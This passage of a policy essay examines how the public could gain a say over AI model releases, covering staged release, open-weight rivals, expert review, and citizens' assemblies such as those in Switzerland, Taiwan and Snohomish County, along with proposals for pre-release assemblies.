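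In all three, the public would influence a particular release only indirectly. Residents could vote for a different president or Congress. If the regulator made its standards through ordinary federal rulemaking, anyone could also comment on a draft. But that process often takes a year or more, and some advocates of licensing want to exempt AI regulators from parts of it so they can keep up with the technology. Beyer has asked "experts and safety leaders" for advice on the SAFE AI draft, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

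None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so state legislatures could still forbid what federal officials allowed. Residents would therefore have a second way to oppose a release, which San Franciscans lacked when California took charge of regulating driverless taxis.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months. At that pace, companies could release at least three more versions before the new standards applied.

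### Rivals and open-weight models

A developer can keep a dangerous ability away from the public only until someone else offers it. In December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared three months into a six-month restriction, defenders would have only three months to prepare.

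Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted for about two months before it released Fable 5, so the restriction could have been useful throughout. The time for fixing software may also be longer than three months, because Raschka compared models already open to the public, and leading developers have stronger unreleased ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

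Developers also cannot recall open-weight models, because they lose control of the weights once they publish them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. American regulators have limited reach over Chinese developers, and their powers at home are uncertain. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

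A developer that plans a staged release can lose control of the timing. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers and intended to release the model's weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper estimates that substantial research into a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

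This seriously limits what can be learned from a staged release. The worked example allowed three years for harm to become visible. Three months may be long enough to find out that a model helps people break into banks, but it is too short to find out whether children learn less after years of using one for homework.

RANE warns that American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice. He says that when recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety measure, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then took more interest in the measure. He has a commercial interest in this account, and it gives little reason to expect the same from a developer that isn't competing for the same staff. But it is a reason to think that one company's caution can sometimes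 influence others.

Open-weight rivals also weaken staged release's protection against misuse more than its protection against lock-in. One skilled criminal with a downloaded model can do great damage, but lock-in requires many users, and most people use AI through a finished product instead of running a model themselves. If the largest companies held back a new kind of agent for a year, schools, shops and employers would probably have more time to set terms for it, even though enthusiasts could build something similar. This advantage would shrink if a rival turned an open-weight model into an equally popular app.

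### Lower risk without consent

Anthropic's restrictions may have prevented crimes, but the people they protected had no say in them. A government agency that decides in secret ranks no higher than a company on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, although voters can at least remove the president who directs the agency.

Early access also gives some organisations an advantage over others. An approved security firm gets a tool its competitors lack, while a hospital without access must wait for others to find the flaws in its software. When Anthropic chooses the early users, a commercial supplier decides who gets this advantage. If officials choose, as they did with GPT-5.6, companies have a reason to stay on good terms with the administration. The selection can be sensible in both cases, but the organisations it disadvantages have no vote on it.

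*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could choose who gets early access. Outside testers might then report bad results without fear that the developer would end their access. A board would also reach a wider range of users, who might find problems that a company's usual partners would miss. The evidence would be more trustworthy, but the developer could still decide what to do with it. The public could refuse a release only if a legislature let the board, or some other public body, block the next stage.

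Safety reviews also leave out much of what the public may want to decide. The government's classified test measures hacking ability, Anthropic's filters deal with misuse, and OpenAI's proposed limits concern human control. None of these covers whether people want agents to answer their emails, or whether they want AI to improve this quickly at all. *Transformer* reports that its poll found American voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. A poll is not a considered public decision, but voters clearly have a view on the pace of AI development.

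### The case for expert review under elected government

Voters elect a legislature, which sets the purpose of a drug safety law and leaves regulators who understand the evidence to decide which medicines to approve. Most people accept this arrangement, and there is a good argument for treating AI models the same way. Specialists can judge better than the public whether a model could break into a power company's network, and a mistake could hurt millions of people who never used the product.

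Expert review can also move faster than public debate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A public hearing on a newly discovered software flaw might warn attackers before anyone had fixed it. On this view, officials who answer to an elected president and use classified tests are acting as officials in a democracy should. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order created the framework that workable regulation would need, but should have made it mandatory.

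This argument supports the proposed laws better than it supports what happened in June. A medicines regulator gets its power from a statute, publishes the standards it applies and must defend its decisions in court. The recall of Fable 5 relied on a power over exports that, as Cato observed, the industry had no reason to expect. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the assessment that the episode was further evidence that a more stable regulatory system is needed.

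The speed of the decision doesn't excuse the failure to publish reasons for it. Within two weeks of blocking ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority published its terms for restoring the service. American officials could have done something similar for Fable 5 while keeping the technical details of any flaw secret.

The analogy with medicines also assumes that experts can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Drug regulators have decades of experience with clinical trials, but *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that adequate tests for AI do not exist yet and that researchers cannot say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. It recommends licensing private testers to attract money and talent to the problem, which may eventually produce better tests. Until then, experts who call a model safe are partly judging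 how much risk other people should bear, and expertise in computing gives them no special authority to decide that.

Expert review under a published law would therefore be legitimate enough for an urgent, technical danger such as a model's ability to attack computer networks. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk, let specialists apply it and require them to explain each decision afterwards. Expert review is harder to justify for decisions about how fast AI should advance or which kinds of work it should take over, because disagreements about those decisions are mostly about what people want.

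## Citizens' assemblies and public consultations on AI

Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls asking people what they want from AI give only broad indications of how they would judge particular rules. A citizens' assembly is meant to produce more considered answers. Its organisers choose residents by lot to mirror the population, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

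Since 2023, companies, universities and governments have consulted groups of ordinary people about AI, in formats ranging from single-afternoon sessions to full assemblies. They usually did so after the technology was in use, and none of the exercises described here gave participants the power to stop a release.

### A Swiss assembly from invitation to report

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* divides the work of running an assembly into what happens before, during and after the meetings. The AI centre at EPFL, a federal technology institute in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva to organise one such assembly, held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025.

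According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly drawn addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office, and 734 people answered a survey about AI. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 members from these volunteers by a lottery weighted to give people from under-represented groups a better chance. About 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, for example, compared with 37.5% of the members.

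Weighting can correct only for traits that the organisers measured. Of the people invited, 2.5% were willing to give up two weekends. They may have differed from everyone else in ways the survey did not cover, such as how much they enjoyed debating technology.

On the first day, members heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center and questioned two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they heard from more experts and identified eight groups of issues, which they cut to five on the third. They spent the last day drafting proposals, editing the wording together on a large screen and voting where they disagreed.

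The members produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit AI users and providers. They also wanted everyone to remain free to choose whether to use AI. By then, 70% of the survey's respondents had already used ChatGPT or a similar assistant. No public authority had asked for the proposals, and none was required to respond to them.

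The organisers had some interest in the result. One proposal calls for lasting public funding of AI research and lists EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped build, among the possible recipients. Members also left with a more favourable view of AI on average. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and nothing suggests that anyone steered them, but members cannot easily judge a programme's neutrality without knowing which speakers or arguments it left out.

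A group of 40 is also too small to show what a divided public thinks. If 55% of the population supported a proposal, a perfectly random group of 40 would still have about a 32% chance of containing no majority for it. A close vote in an assembly is therefore weak evidence of public opinion. The members' reasons, and any proposal that nearly all of them accept, are more useful.

### The Democracy Levels

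Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels rank public power from L0, where a company or government decides alone, to L5. At L1 the public gives advice. At L2 it makes a decision that the company or government may still change or veto under rules fixed beforehand, and at L3 its decision is binding. At L4 a binding process also starts automatically under set conditions, such as when a company prepares to deploy a new model. At L5 the public's institutions also decide when and how to use such processes.

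An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 for individual posts, because it regularly makes binding decisions about them, but its broader policy opinions are only advice. The board is not meant to represent the public, so a high level does not by itself make a process democratic. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving binding power to a badly informed or unrepresentative group can be risky. Several of them work for organisations that design or run public deliberation, and two work for Meta. The scale is still useful because it separates how well people deliberated from whether anyone had to act on the result.

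Ovadya and colleagues put the Anthropic and Meta exercises at L1. The other placements below apply the same test.

| Exercise | Participants | Question | Timing | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | What principles should a chatbot follow? | After Claude's release | L1 |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How should chatbots behave? | Weeks after Meta launched its assistant | L1 |
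| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | Ten research teams | How could the public help set rules for AI? | After ChatGPT's release | Research only |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 people | How should platforms use AI against false information? | After the problem had spread | L1 |
| Cross-company forum, 2025 | Members of the public | What should AI agents do? | After the first agents, before Dots and Muse | L1 |
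| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 residents | What should be done about AI? | After mass adoption | No authority involved |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 or 40 residents | How should the county use AI? | After some local governments had started using it | L1 |

### Consultations run by AI companies

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles. In 2023 it worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to see what the American public would put in one. About 1,000 people used Polis, an online tool, to propose statements and vote on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and voted on an average of 34 each, or about 3% of the total. Because participants voted on so few statements and could not reply to one another's, the exercise was closer to a survey than to an assembly.

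Anthropic removed duplicate statements, reworded the most popular ones and trained a small research model on them. About half of the ideas matched Anthropic's own constitution, but the public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. In Anthropic's tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's constitution and did about as well at mathematics and language.

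Anthropic later used one principle from the exercise, about disability, to train a model it released, but the company chose which principle to use. Ovadya and colleagues note that the exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them. A promise to adopt the result would have made it L3.

Meta's community forums involve more discussion. Participants read briefing material, meet in small online groups, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. The first large forum, in late 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. The 2023 forum on generative AI covered Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants generally accepted that a chatbot might seem human or remember past conversations, as long as it told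 users. Meta used the results only to inform its decisions. It also chose the question, asking how chatbots should behave rather than whether it should add one to apps that billions of people already used.

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI should follow, and said the results would not bind it. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the company was considering how far a broader group of people could settle questions of AI policy. The grants produced useful tools but did not transfer any decisions to the public. In 2025, OpenAI compared its rules for model behavior with the views of about 1,000 people and changed some of the rules, which was a step up to L1.

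OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project had earlier surveyed a thousand Americans. According to another transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, thought the main message was that nobody wanted OpenAI alone to adjust one set of values for everyone. Tang favours such exercises and gave this reading before the final report was finished.

The cross-company forum on AI agents had the best timing. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it in 2025 with several technology companies, including Meta. Some agents were already on sale, but Meta and OpenAI did not launch Muse and Dots until 2026. At that point, a company could still easily have kept agents away from people's bank accounts. But the forum could only advise the companies, which remained free to release what they liked.

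### Taiwan's assembly and the anti-fraud law

Advocates often cite Taiwan because a law followed its assembly within months. In a talk published on archive.tw, Tang presents the assembly as a response to scammers who had been using AI to put celebrities in fake advertisements. According to Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, the discussions produced three measures: labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses, and slowing down services that refused to comply. The website also reports that 85% of the assembly agreed and that the law passed with support from several parties.

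In *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says the subject was how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", a much broader topic than fraud. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab describes it the same way in *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. On the afternoon of 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in 44 groups. They watched two short videos, discussed four questions and put their own questions to eight experts. Software managed speaking time and prompted quiet members to talk. The table shows how opinion changed on some of the proposals.

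| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI damages information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they are fixed | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
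| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Support for fines was very high before anyone had discussed them, so an ordinary poll would have shown the government much the same thing. The discussion seems to have mattered far more for the disclosure of algorithms, where support fell by 27.5 points. Unlike a poll, an assembly can reveal this kind of change, but without a comparison group we cannot be sure that the discussion caused it. The answers about responsibility are less helpful because large majorities gave the main responsibility both to the platforms and to the government, without really choosing between them.

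The organisers matched participants to the wider population by age, sex and region, and Tang describes the two groups as statistically the same. But people who seldom work online were almost absent from the discussion, which was about how to protect the public online. Of the participants surveyed, 92.7% needed a computer or the internet for work, when the organisers had aimed for about 54%. Some 88% had at least a college degree.

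Taiwan's cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud measures on 9 May (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). The legislature passed the main act on 12 July (Tseng and Yang, *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*). The act took effect on 31 July, and rules for platforms followed that autumn (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms*, 2024).

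Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that Taiwanese law requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements, publish the advertisers' names and make sure that AI-generated likenesses are labelled. Platforms have 24 hours to remove a suspected scam after the authorities notify them, and may have to compensate victims if they fail. In serious cases the government can restrict access to the whole platform.

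The assembly probably did not cause this law. The cabinet approved the bill only 47 days after the assembly met, and officials had probably started drafting such a detailed bill before the meeting. In its report, the ministry says only that the participants' opinions "correspond" to the draft. The survey results it published include no vote on making platforms compensate victims, one of the law's most important rules. The assembly may well have helped ministers defend the bill against the platforms, but Tang's account suggests a more direct influence than the official record does.

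Taiwan enforced the law in July 2025, when the ministry fined Meta NT$15 million (about $512,000) over 23 advertisements with incomplete information about the advertiser (TRT World, *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency*, 2025). Meta's 2024 revenue averaged more than that every two minutes, so the threat to restrict access probably matters more than the fines.

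*Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (2026) reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. The total does not measure the law's success, because it includes removals from the four months before the law took effect and leaves out the advertisements that Meta missed.

### Local and regional governments

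A county or city can rarely stop a company from releasing a model, but it can decide what its own offices use. In August 2025 a public radio station reported that some local governments in Washington State were already using AI without clear policies. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, then asked residents chosen by lot how it should use AI.

Snohomish County residents met over three weekends in the spring of 2026 and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations on AI. They considered bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres, as well as how AI might improve county services. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number of residents as 40, while Sanford's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives 29. If the difference is due to 11 people dropping out, it matters because those who leave are often the ones with the least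 free time.

In July the county council formally recognised the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Recognition does not oblige the council to adopt anything, but unlike the Swiss organisers, the county has the authority to carry out most of what its residents asked for.

The Brussels region has a recurring citizens' assembly on climate policy. For its fourth round, in autumn 2026, the region planned to bring together about 65 residents to discuss responsible digital technology and make recommendations to the regional government, according to *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026). A recurring assembly can reuse its procedures, and a government that ignores one round will still have to deal with the next.

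Good recommendations can fail even when a government broadly agrees with them, as happened in Canada. The Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression called for a digital regulator and an ombudsperson, among other measures described in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In February 2024 the government introduced an online harms bill that would have created similar offices, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The assemblies had disbanded by then, and nobody was obliged to bring their proposals back.

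### Proposals for national and global assemblies

Others want to consult the public on AI at a higher level. An Irish parliamentary committee made such proposals in December 2025 and June 2026, and there has been a call in Edinburgh for a standing assembly. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants the United Nations dialogue on AI governance to include community assemblies and global deliberation. It held events in Geneva in July 2026 and sent the organisers recommendations for the next dialogue. The UN dialogue is a forum for discussion and does not license products, so if the campaign succeeded, governments would hear the public's views but the public would not gain control over any release.

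In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang make the most ambitious proposal, a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, that would help set the pace of development. They compare the companies to hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, though any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter would prefer the stag but will settle for the hare if they lose confidence in the others.

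Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each gain 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 3 and the other gets nothing. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. It should slow down if *p* is above two-thirds. Anyone who could make each company more than two-thirds confident that the other will slow down would end the race without forcing either to stop.

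The result changes if the only company to race gains 5 instead of 3. It could then expect 2 + 3*p* from racing, which is always more than the 4*p* it could expect from not racing. Reassurance would achieve nothing, and only a penalty could stop the race. Landemore and Tang think the real situation is closer to the stag hunt, because a temporary lead is worth little if it ends in disaster. Whether this is so depends on how likely companies and governments think disaster is, and their estimates vary widely.

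Landemore and Tang are right that evaluators hired by a company to judge it by its own standards will not fully reassure its rivals. An independent assembly might set standards that more people trust. But its members could not inspect a data centre themselves, so they would still depend on inspectors. Those inspectors would need access in both the United States and China, which would be harder to arrange than the assembly itself.

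### Public relations and organised interests

Some critics call assemblies public relations, or "citizenwashing". They say a company or government chooses the question, pays the facilitators, publishes the recommendations it likes and describes the result as the will of the people. They cite the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds, where the organisers gave members virtual-reality goggles and a virtual-reality artist spoke about the freedom such worlds offered. The panel's recommendations were friendly to business, and a programme like this makes it hard to tell whether members sincerely reached that view.

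The criticism is convincing when the convenor can use the recommendations it likes and ignore the rest, as Meta and Anthropic could. It is weaker against assemblies in general, because a convenor can limit its own freedom beforehand by letting someone else set the question and promising to publish and answer every recommendation. Ovadya and colleagues argue that their levels help outsiders notice when an organisation claims to be more democratic than it is.

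Other critics object that assemblies rest on a misunderstanding of how democracy works. They argue that people gain political power through lasting groups such as parties, unions, churches and patients' associations. These groups bargain repeatedly and accept a defeat because they expect another chance to win. An assembly brings strangers together for a few weekends and then dissolves, so nobody is left to fight for its recommendations. One of their examples is the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and donors' families argued about its formula for a decade before they reached a compromise that most could accept.

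Canada's experience supports this view. But organised groups have an unfair advantage when a technology is new, as the car trade had over pedestrians in Los Angeles. Choosing assembly members by lottery gives a place to people whom no group yet represents. A sensible arrangement would use both assemblies and organised groups. Unions, companies and consumer groups could give evidence to an assembly in public, then campaign for the recommendations they support.

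Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI software that summarises comments can let assemblies grow beyond tens or hundreds of participants. In an experiment published in 2024, Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" drafted statements to express a group's common ground, and participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. However, participants wrote to the machine and rated its drafts without having to persuade one another. This may be a good way to find existing agreement, but it is less likely to give participants a reason to change their minds or to make them willing to defend the result.

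### Speed and national borders

Assemblies are slow compared with AI companies. Recruitment for the Swiss assembly took several weeks, and the organisers published their final report about three months after the last meeting. An assembly on a single AI model could easily report after a newer version had replaced it. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, followed by a global assembly and ideally local referendums, but acknowledges that there may not be enough time.

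Organisers should therefore ask assemblies about questions that change more slowly than the models. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that one assembly could set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly in an emergency, and another could later review whether they kept to them. An assembly might also decide whether an agent may spend money without its owner's approval. That decision would apply to every new version, and members would not need to understand the latest one.

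An assembly can also be held sooner if its organisers accept less discussion. Taiwan's experts met on 6 February 2024 to review the reading material, and the participants deliberated less than seven weeks later, but they had only an afternoon for four complicated questions. That gave them time to react to proposals others had written, but not to write their own as the Swiss members did.

A country can set terms for any service that earns money from its residents, even if the provider is foreign. Taiwan's law, for example, requires foreign advertising platforms to appoint a local representative, and the government has fined an American company under it. A country has much less influence over an open-weight model that people download from abroad, or over research in another country that could endanger everyone. Companies may also withdraw from a small market instead of changing their product,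 though residents who had deliberated about the rule beforehand might be more willing to accept that loss.

### A trigger before release and a duty to respond

The features suggested below for a better process are mainly ones that past citizens' assemblies and public consultations on AI lacked. Nobody has yet tried all of them together on an AI release.

The companies consulted the public when it suited them. A law could instead require an assembly whenever a company plans to offer a substantially new kind of product to more than, say, a million people. The requirement should depend on what the product may do, such as make purchases or act as a companion to children, because a new version often changes little. The company would hold off general release until the assembly reported, but for no more than perhaps four months, so that nobody could block a product by delaying the assembly. There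 is a precedent in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a moratorium was in force while residents reviewed genetic research.

Members of a citizens' assembly should be able to recommend refusing a technology or running a limited trial, as well as setting conditions on its use. If they are asked only how a product should behave, they have already lost the most important choice, which is whether to adopt it.

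The responsible authority should answer each recommendation in writing by a set date. L2, under which recommendations take effect unless the authority rejects them on grounds published in advance, seems the best starting point. Elected officials would keep the final decision, but they would have to reject a recommendation openly instead of letting it lapse. It may be reasonable to make recommendations binding later, when assemblies have a record that people can judge. A political promise can also work without a law, as it did when Stockholm's parties agreed to respect the referendum on the congestion charge.

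An organiser with no stake in AI should choose the experts and publish how many people refused the invitation to take part. Paying members and covering their childcare would help those who cannot afford to give up several weekends.

An authority could convene two assemblies that hear the same evidence but have no contact with each other. If both reached the same conclusion, it would be harder to attribute the result to one persuasive member or an unrepresentative selection of members. If they disagreed, the authority would know that the public had not settled the question, and could allow a small trial while it gathered better evidence.

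The same members should meet again a year after the decision to examine what happened. Taiwan's participants never had to judge whether the anti-fraud law reduced the number of people who lost money. They would have been well placed to ask the platforms for better figures than a count of deleted advertisements.
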